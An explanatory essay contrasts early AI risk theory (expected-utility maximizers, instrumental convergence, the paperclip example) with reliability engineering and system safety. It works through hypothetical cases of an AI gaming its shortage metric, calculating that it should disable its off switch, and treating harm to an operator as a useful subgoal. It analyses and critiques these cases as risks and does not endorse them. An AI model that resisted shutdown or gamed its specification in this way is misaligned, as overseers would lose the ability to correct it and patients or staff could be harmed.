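# Why early AI risk thinking drew on decision theory and agent design, not reliability engineering

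## Two ways of asking whether a machine is safe

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small number of philosophers, mathematicians and online writers worked out most of the case that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. They modelled the future machine as an agent, meaning a single decision-maker with a goal that acts on an outside world, and they took their tools from decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Engineers who keep aircraft, reactors and medical devices safe had their own, decades-older tools, but took little part in the debate. Both history and argument led the first group to use ideal agents rather than the engineers' methods, and people on both sides still disagree about whether they chose well.

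Suppose a hospital puts an AI in charge of its drug supply. The AI forecasts what each ward will need, places orders and moves stock around the building. Its developers have told it to minimize recorded shortages.

The writers who led the early debate worked chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. These early theorists would ask what this machine would do if it pursued its goal extremely well. A mediocre version orders more morphine. A far more capable one might work out that a shortage counts only when a nurse records it, and make recording tedious. It might also stop anyone from switching it off, since shortages go up when nobody is ordering. The harm occurs even though every part of the machine works, because its specification, the statement of what it should do, left out most of what the hospital cared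 about.

The safety engineer asks instead how the machine, staff and procedures together could reach a harmful state. For example, the stock screen might list a drug as available as soon as it is ordered, before it has been delivered. Nobody might notice, because the pharmacists stopped counting the shelves by hand when the software was introduced. The software doesn't need to be intelligent for this to happen, and its goal hardly matters.

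The theorists most feared a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want from it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote MIRI's reason for starting alignment work early: a system whose assigned objectives do not fully capture ours will probably end up with "incentives that catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". In its ideal form, such a system is an expected-utility maximizer, which scores each action's possible outcomes on a fixed scale, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total.

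### Reliability and its arithmetic

The engineers' side has two traditions, reliability engineering and system safety. According to Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), reliability engineering grew out of military electronics after the Second World War. Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, is the best-known advocate of system safety, so her account of reliability engineering is not neutral.

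Reliability engineers study failures. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams gives the usual definition of reliability as the probability that an item will perform its intended function, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The number is meaningless unless the function, time and conditions are all specified. Adams's example is an aircraft navigation set with a reliability of 0.9991 over the next ten hours of flight, which means there are nine chances in 10,000 that it will not work as required.

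Two products with the same average lifetime can have different chances of surviving a given job. Adams compares two makers whose products both last 100 hours on average. The first maker's product is as likely to fail in its first hour as in any later hour it reaches, so its chance of surviving a ten-hour job is e^(−10/100), or 0.905. The second maker's failures follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so its product's chance is 0.988.

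The standard way to raise reliability is redundancy: fit several parts that can each do the job, so that the function fails only when all of them do. Analysts estimate the gain with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards, through AND and OR junctions, to the combinations of faults that would produce it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, set out the method for the US nuclear regulator. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updates it, and includes this sum for three redundant parts that each have one chance in 1,000 of failing:

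10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

That is one in a billion, if the parts fail independently. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause, such as a manufacturing flaw, that disables all three. The chance of losing all three that way is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times greater. Three copies of the hospital's ordering software would share every bug, so the one-in-a-billion figure would not apply to them.

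NASA's analysts call probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", a sign that the analyst has missed likelier routes to the event. They also advise against modelling conditions outside the design, and against modelling "errors of commission", in which a person does something nobody foresaw, because the list of possible actions would be almost endless. This advice is sensible for a fuel valve, but a fault tree drawn by these rules leaves out the unforeseen actions that worried early AI risk theorists.

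Numbers like these feed into assurance, the use of argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe before and during use. Leveson describes how engineers of commercial aircraft trace each danger to components and give every component a reliability target, so that the aircraft as a whole meets the regulator's figure. For a nuclear plant, engineers rely on several independent barriers, and no single failure of an active part may disable any of them. Both industries change their designs slowly and learn from each accident. Assurance can also become outdated. After the Paris crash, an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still think the DC-10's baggage door was safe. He replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," according to C. O. Miller, one of the founders of system safety.

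### Hazards and system safety

System safety began among people who could not accept learning from accidents at that pace. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. These losses were usually blamed on pilot error, but that could not explain accidents with ballistic missiles, which had no pilots. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had exploded in their silos. In one silo, the designers had planned the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered lowering one.

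Aircraft designers had relied on "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash, changing the design and flying again. Even one accident with a nuclear warhead was unacceptable, so the Department of Defense began to require analysis that would find dangers at the design stage. Early AI risk theorists later argued that the dangers of superintelligence also had to be found at the design stage, for much the same reason.

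System safety defines its core terms without the word "failure". In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, which may be of life, property, or the mission, or damage to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with some worst-case set of conditions in its surroundings, will lead to an accident. In the hospital, a ward with no insulin is a hazard, a patient arriving in diabetic crisis is the outside condition, and the patient's death is the accident. The pharmacy can control its insulin stock but not who falls ill, and Leveson frames the definition so that hazards are things designers can do something about.

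Leveson's definition of a hazard also excludes any state that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in the air could crash, but listing "in the air" as a hazard isn't useful, so for air traffic control the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. The US military standard defines hazards more broadly. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference for systems engineers, quotes it as covering any "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. Not all specialists accept Leveson's wording. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin considers her glossary the best in the field, but he uses a simple example to argue that her definition of hazard fails and that the alternatives are no better.

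A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal is a hazard under the military definition from the day someone turns it on, but arguably not under Leveson's, because running is the machine's normal state, just as flying is an aircraft's. The early theorists thought the danger lay in this normal operation.

### Reliable and unsafe, unreliable and safe

Leveson's central claim is that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. It is easier to overlook that something unreliable can be safe. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but they can prevent an accident when the procedure is wrong for the circumstances. A machine that fails into a harmless state is also unreliable but safe.

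Sometimes the two properties conflict. A pressure tank that is made stronger relative to its working pressure will go longer between failures, but when it does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

The hospital's software could fill every order as specified for years and still endanger patients if its specification treats two strengths of a drug as the same item. It could also crash every week and harm no one if each ward keeps three days' stock and a pad of paper order forms.

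The IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, draws nearly the same distinction as Leveson, with reliability concerning whether a system performs its function and safety whether it causes unintended harm. But Leveson said in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that engineers learn to treat the two as one. She explained that this confusion did little damage with older electromechanical machines, because exhaustive testing could remove the design errors, leaving only broken parts or operator mistakes to cause accidents. Nobody can test large software exhaustively, and more and more accidents now happen even though every part has met its requirements.

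Compared with these cases, the theorists' hospital machine is plainly reliable and unsafe. It meets its specification better than anyone expected, and people come to harm. The question of why early AI risk thinking passed over engineering therefore concerns two disciplines, reliability engineering and system safety, and the second was closer to the theorists' concerns. Reliability engineers have little to offer on a machine that never malfunctions. System safety engineers share the theorists' starting point, that flawless performance may itself be the problem. Their discipline also developed around the kind of project that advanced AI most resembles. Leveson explains the choice of system safety in both defence and space by what the two fields share, including novel designs, unproven technology and limits on testing. It is harder to explain why the theorists made so little use of system safety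 than why they ignored reliability engineering.

To judge whether a machine is safe, theorists who used the agent model looked at its goal and how skillfully it might pursue that goal. System safety engineers separate the mission (supply the wards) from the constraints on how anyone may achieve it (never leave a ward without insulin), and then work out which people, devices and rules will enforce each constraint. An expected-utility maximizer has no such separation, because everything that matters has to go into the one scale it maximizes. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that later AI safety research has also mostly concerned the mathematics inside the model, including the objective function, and has not dealt properly with how people use the system.

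A theorist could answer that constraints hold only while the machine cannot get round them. That answer is weak for ordinary hospital software, which has no way past a locked cupboard, but serious for a superintelligence, because hazard analysis was developed for components that do not search for gaps in their own safeguards. Hazard analysis has since expanded to cover attacks. In the lecture slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson counts intentional losses as part of safety and cites a defence programme whose analysts had found weaknesses that the SolarWinds hackers later exploited. Those adversaries were people outside the system, and it is an open question whether the method would also work for an adversary that is itself one of the components.

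Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the fields by method. In their view, theoretical arguments about what goals a highly intelligent machine might have, or about why such machines would tend to gather resources, are not engineering. But they count research on badly specified rewards, which grew out of the same worry, as a form of hazard identification. By that test, some of the theorists' successors have been doing safety engineering.

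### Chronology, 1960 to 2016

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that people must be sure of the purpose they put into a machine |
| 1962 | The US Air Force publishes the first military specification on system safety |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines |
| 1967 | A fire kills three Apollo astronauts; NASA afterwards hires Jerome Lederer to head safety for crewed flight |
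| 1969 | The US Department of Defense issues MIL-STD-882, the first system safety standard |
| 1981 | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the handbook by Vesely and colleagues |
| 1995 | Leveson publishes *Safeware*, a textbook on computers and system safety |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI |
| 2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
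| 2008 | The computer scientist Steve Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives" |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts the forum LessWrong |
| 2011 | Leveson publishes *Engineering a Safer World* |
| 2013 | Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox propose a safety engineering for human-level AI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter on research into robust and beneficial AI |
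| 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Stuart Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |

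## The expected-utility maximizer as a model of advanced AI

The early theorists' ideal machine, the expected-utility maximizer, takes the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a, this is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o|a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o, its score on the machine's fixed scale. The formula puts no limit on what U measures. It could be lives saved, or the number of shortages that nurses record.

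This is one decision rule among many. The early theorists thought it special because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences obey four axioms, an observer can describe the agent as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. If they break even one axiom, no utility function fits. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms formally. In words, with the hospital's ordering software as the agent, they are:

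| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | The software can rank an hour without morphine against a week without gauze |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | If morphine comes before insulin and insulin before gauze, morphine comes before gauze |
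| Independence | Mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not reverse a preference between them | If it prefers one supplier to another, it still does when a strike is equally likely to stop either delivery |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and another loses to Y | It would give up a certain half-delivery for a good enough chance of a full one, but not for a tiny chance |

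The software does not have to calculate expected utility to count as an expected-utility maximizer, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its choices. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so an analyst can assign a utility of 1 to finishing a job and 0 to not finishing it.

### The money pump

The usual argument that a capable agent should obey the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent who breaks an axiom poorer, with nothing gained in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs only a little pay,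 but prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large.

The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap contract A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate prefers each new contract to the one it replaces, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who foresees the swaps could avoid losing money. Suppose only the last swap costs money. The candidate knows that accepting B would lead to paying for that swap and ending up with A minus $20, which is worse than C. So the candidate takes C and stops there.

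Gustafsson therefore moves the payment to the beginning. The dean first offers to end the meeting and leave the candidate with A for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the candidate refuses B, the dean will offer C. A candidate who looks ahead reasons backward from the last offer. The candidate would take C over A, so refusing B means getting C. The candidate prefers B to C, so refusing the opening offer means getting B. Because the candidate prefers A to B even after paying $20, the candidate pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. Gustafsson finds arguments of this kind for the first three axioms, but for continuity finds only "almost a money-pump argument".

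### From the textbook to the paperclip

AI researchers had adopted the rational agent as a model for reasons unrelated to danger. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, treats AI as the study of agents, systems that take in observations and choose actions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), classifies theories of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they take humans or rationality as their standard. Researchers increasingly chose rational action. Hutter thought this had brought some order to the field but was only a framework, because it left open how an agent should learn about an unknown world.

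Hutter's remedy was AIXI, a complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two existing theories. Decision theory gives the best action when the agent knows the true probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities when it does not. AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until a final cycle m. A simplified version of its rule is

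aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every computer program q that fits the history so far and, given the planned actions, would produce the observations and rewards under consideration. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI drops any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed. The weights correspond to P in the first formula, and the total reward in square brackets corresponds to U. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI plans through its last cycle, choosing the best action at each step and averaging over what might happen next.

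No computer can run AIXI exactly. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the route to superintelligence, explains that no other agent collects more reward on average over all computable worlds with these weights. Hutter also asked what would happen if someone put AIXI in a humanoid robot and let it loose in society. He thought it would probably improve itself and might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, gave an award for the measure of intelligence that goes with AIXI.

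Bostrom had already brought the single-minded agent into the debate about risk in 2003, when *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that a general superintelligence would be better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a tool. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The example was a warning, but Bostrom also proposed a single top goal as a design feature. He acknowledged that humans may have no identifiable top goal, but he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit one, as long as it was friendly, because an agent with a clear top goal has no reason to exchange it for another.

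Omohundro then argued that machines would turn into maximizers whatever their designers intended. In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Economic competition and natural selection both work against such irrationality, but only where a rival is currently exploiting it. A machine that can rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and remove those that didn't take too many resources to repair. Omohundro concluded that the limit of this process is the expected-utility maximizer. He added that such a machine would protect its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would stop serving the present goal.

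Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put these ideas into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

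By Bostrom's reasoning, even a modest goal can be unsafe. A maximizer that had to make only 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check and recheck its count. Each check would add less expected utility than the last, but the machine would continue as long as no other action offered more.

### The argument and the off switch

Put together, the argument from expected utility to self-preservation runs like this:

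1. A machine whose preferences break the axioms can lose resources for nothing.
2. A capable enough machine will find and remove the causes of such losses, and so will come to choose as an expected-utility maximizer does.
3. Its utility will depend on how the world turns out in the future.
4. For almost any utility function of that kind, the machine will achieve more if it is still running, still has the same goal and controls more resources.
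5. An intelligent machine will recognize this.
6. Nothing else that it values will outweigh the gain.

The conclusion is that the machine will protect itself, protect its goal and gather resources, whatever that goal is. Bostrom words this cautiously, writing that agents would care about their survival "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and "to some degree". Summaries of the argument often leave out the last premise, although the conclusion depends on it.

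For example, a machine might have one task, worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the machine off first. The machine can disable the switch, but the time and effort would reduce its utility by 0.02.

Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A maximizer disables the switch even if it neither fears death nor dislikes its operators. If people used the switch only once in a hundred tasks, the maximizer would leave it alone, because that would give an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for disabling it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this reasoning to roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug the robot. If a chess robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist, even by murder, becomes a useful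 subgoal, since a simple chess utility function gives murder no negative weight. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained the idea to friends, while some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue against it.

A reliability engineer would ask only how often the same switch works on demand. If the chance that someone presses it is 0.1 and it fails once in 1,000 presses, the chance that someone presses it and the machine keeps running is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. A second, independent switch with the same failure rate cuts that to one in ten million. These figures hold only if the machine does not interfere with its switches.

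Extra switches also help in the theorists' calculation, but only because the machine has to disable every one of them. Disabling each switch lowers the machine's utility by 0.02, so with five switches, disabling them is no better than leaving them alone, and with six it is worse. If the task were worth 100 instead of 1, it would take more than 500 switches to make disabling them the worse choice.

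### Do capable agents have to be maximizers?

Thornley denies that any theorem supports the opening of this argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose that may be false. Thornley traces the confusion to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked the completeness and continuity axioms.

Completeness forbids one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference, so it is less trivial than it sounds, even though an agent always has to do something. The permitted way is indifference. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, because adding one dollar to either pot will settle the choice. The forbidden way is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to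 the egg may well not settle the choice.

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back, without ever acting against a preference. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and knows in advance which trades are coming is safe from every money pump for completeness, and the policy never makes it act against its preferences.

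Gustafsson's arguments assume that only the options still ahead should affect a choice, whereas choices under Thornley's policy also depend on past options. Gustafsson holds that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. But he is asking what rationality requires, and the argument about AI depends on predicting what machines will do. Thornley has the stronger case on prediction, because a programmer can make a machine remember what it has turned down, whether or not philosophers would call the result rational.

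Incomplete preferences might even make a machine easier to switch off. A useful machine must prefer some better plan to some worse one. In a LessWrong comment, Thornley, writing as EJT, points out that if its preferences are complete and transitive, it must also have a preference between shutdown and at least one of the two plans. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the worse plan, it must prefer the better plan to shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack a preference between shutdown and either plan, and might then have no reason to give up 0.02 to disable the switch. Incomplete preferences do not guarantee this, however, because an agent could have incomplete preferences about eggs and albums and still resist shutdown.

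Bostrom doubted that the threat of exploitation gives agents much reason to make their beliefs follow the rules of probability. An agent whose beliefs break those rules can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits them. But an agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

### Does maximizing something mean having a goal?

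Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, accepted the mathematics and asked what it implied about a machine's behavior. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, explains that whatever a machine does, some utility function ranks exactly that history above all others. For example, a machine that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that values twitching. So we can't infer anything about whether a machine will try to keep people from switching it off just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

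Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, found this technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defended a connection. The one-line summary on the AI Impacts blog (2021) is that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour even when they permit it. Suppose that half of the hospital machine's routines fill the wards' shelves and the other half empty them to save money. If the machine removes the conflict, it will probably serve one purpose more steadily, and is unlikely to end up valuing its own exact history of orders. Coherence then pushes machines towards having goals, but the axioms don't show how strongly.

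Shah also doubted that trained systems have the right parts. The classic argument assumes a general intelligence into which designers plug a utility function, so that a wrong function leads to disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he described systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good behaviour, as bundles of rules of thumb that had tended to earn reward. He expected that later, more general systems would be a similar mishmash, from which nobody could separate out the objective. When the interviewers asked why that would be safer, he replied that he did not know that it was, only that it made him less confident in the original arguments. (A later section takes up how AI systems have behaved since then.)

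### Preferences about actions

The off-switch calculation values only the finished task, not how the machine finishes it, but the axioms don't require this. A utility function can cover actions as well as results, so designers can add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch. Disabling it then scores 0.88, less than the 0.90 for leaving it alone, and the machine is still an expected-utility maximizer. If the task is worth 100, the penalty has to be more than 9.98.

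Omohundro anticipated a version of this idea in his 2008 talk. He said that a machine given a revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to run the changed code. But his argument also implies that a maximizer protects its utility function, so it would protect a revulsion that was part of that function. The main difficulty is wording the rule, because a penalty for disabling the switch does not cover persuading a nurse to disable it unless the designers thought of that. The theorists' original worry about incomplete specifications therefore applies to rules about actions as well as to goals.

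A related objection, made in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, and that no amount of computing power would lead it to plans outside that space. This objection works against Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program with an arm attached, but not against the hospital machine, whose goal concerns real wards and whose actions already affect staff and stock.

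### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many agents will pursue power because it is useful for many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges that inference. Money helps people with many of their goals, but someone who could use more of it may still choose not to pursue it, out of concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender can correctly reply that a pure maximizer with a simple goal, such as the paperclip machine, has no such concerns. But the conclusion then depends on how simple the goals of advanced AI turn out to be, which decision theory cannot determine.

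Showing that a tendency exists "to some degree" is also far from showing that it leads to disaster. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that instrumental convergence cannot show shutdown to be catastrophically difficult without strong further premises, which its defenders have yet to make precise and support. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch gains only 0.08, so a small added penalty or scruple would reverse the choice. Gallow's formal analysis in *Instrumental Divergence* does support part of the convergence thesis. If an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice still leans towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards leaving less to chance.

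### An agent outside its world

Omohundro's chess robot has to understand that it is a machine that can be unplugged, but AIXI, the most fully defined agent of this kind, cannot understand this about itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of its surroundings, or consider other agents like itself. It could predict that rewards stop after certain events, but not that they stop because the computer making its choices has lost power. In 2012, Hutter left open whether AIXI could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

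Hutter and his co-authors do not see this as fatal. In the DeepMind report, they cite a 2025 extension of the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with other agents. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictive half, to which developers then add planning. They still consider it an open question how closely such systems resemble the ideal agent.

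### The human as maximizer

Engineers also use expected utility, but for risk analysis, which quantifies uncertain events so that people can decide what to do about them. Writing from this field, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) assumes in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that a decision-making AI follows von Neumann's axioms and contains a utility function written by analysts. But the best option is the one that maximizes the human decision-maker's expected utility, so the AI's utility function has to match that person's.

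Paté-Cornell considers the attitude to risk the key part of the match. The formula for it, −U″(x)/U′(x), measures how sharply the utility curve bends at the amount x. Suppose the hospital can order from a supplier who is certain to deliver 50 boxes, or from one who is equally likely to deliver 100 or none. If utility is the number of boxes, the curve is straight and both suppliers have an expected utility of 50. If utility is the square root of that number, the certain delivery has an expected utility of 7.07 and the gamble has 5. A pharmacist and a machine with different utility curves could therefore agree on every fact and probability and still place different orders.

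In one of Paté-Cornell's four cases, an AI system recommended a surgical test to a patient whose breast scan and needle biopsy were negative, though the image was still slightly fuzzy. The patient declined because she was less averse to risk than the system, knew more about her own health and had a second medical opinion. She was still free of cancer 25 years later, and Paté-Cornell concludes that her decision turned out to be the right one. In expected-utility theory, however, the quality of her decision depends on the information she had at the time, not on the outcome.

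Paté-Cornell's remedy for a mismatch is to find the risk attitude encoded in the system and change it. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable maximizer would resist that kind of change. Paté-Cornell does not discuss such resistance in the article, even in the case about autonomous combat drones. Paté-Cornell writes that commanders must be able to stop the drones, while recognizing that this ability may also make the system vulnerable. The only adversaries in that case are enemy forces who might hack the system.

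## The forums, institutes and donors among whom the model took hold

The people who brought the expected-utility maximizer into the debate about AI risk had trained in statistics, mathematics, philosophy, economics and physics, or were self-taught. They wrote on mailing lists and blogs and worked at two small institutes.

### From Good's essay to the mailing lists

Early theorists usually started from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an essay by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to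 tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso. They also leave out the essay's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

Good had been Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War, when both worked on breaking German codes. He was also a lifelong Bayesian, who treated probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in. According to Barrat, Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

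Good therefore had the ideas behind the later argument, but he did not combine them. In a 1952 paper, *Rational Decisions*, he recommended that people maximize expected utility, but he did not describe the machine he imagined in 1965 that way. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he tried to explain its behaviour with a theory about groups of brain cells. IBM had asked him in 1960 to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network, and he came to think that such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, a view closer to the AI of the 2020s than that of many of the people who quoted him.

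Engineers heard the idea early. Good based the essay partly on a talk at the IEEE's winter meeting in January 1963, according to his acknowledgements, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces. Thirty years later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Neither talk seems to have led its hosts to start any safety work.

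The idea gained a following among the Extropians, a mainly Californian movement that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Yudkowsky then started another list, SL4, for people no longer shocked by the wildest technological forecasts. In 2000 he and two backers founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence quickly. Within a few years he had concluded that such a machine would be dangerous unless its designers got its goals right, and the institute changed its purpose accordingly.

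### A small institute in Oxford

Bostrom had a more conventional education, in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 2005 James Martin, who had grown rich writing and consulting about computers, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a small part of that money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute.

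The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed and wrote its final report. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the founding researchers' disciplines. The nearest thing to an engineer was Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011 and was known for "exploratory engineering", which uses physics to work out what unbuilt technologies could do, rather than investigating failures such as a particular aircraft crash.

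For its first few years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and AI was not their main subject. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. One staff member complained on LessWrong that without unrestricted money they had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work. This changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human existence and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. By then Omohundro's argument was in print, and Bostrom's two theses were about to follow.

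The institute's staff did know something about ordinary risk analysis. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They argued that the chance of a mistake in the theory or calculation can exceed the probability being estimated. NASA's analysts had a similar reason for distrusting figures of one in a billion.

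From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin also paid the institute £0.9 million to study a problem in the insurance industry. Insurers shared the same imperfect computer models of catastrophes, so one error could hurt all of them at once. A reliability engineer would recognize this problem from redundant parts that share a manufacturing flaw. The researchers produced a scoring system for such risks, but Sandberg writes that the work was "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it on to others. Its staff had the skill and funding for this kind of analysis but did not see it as their job.

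### How a standard for people became a model of machines

The institute also helped create the forum that spread the agent model furthest. In November 2006 the institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, whose main writers were Hanson and Yudkowsky. The blogger Venkatesh Rao remembers it in *EA Safety* (2026) as one personal blog among others, including his own, before its community grew into powerful institutions. Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias almost daily for two years, and in 2009 his posts became the core of LessWrong.

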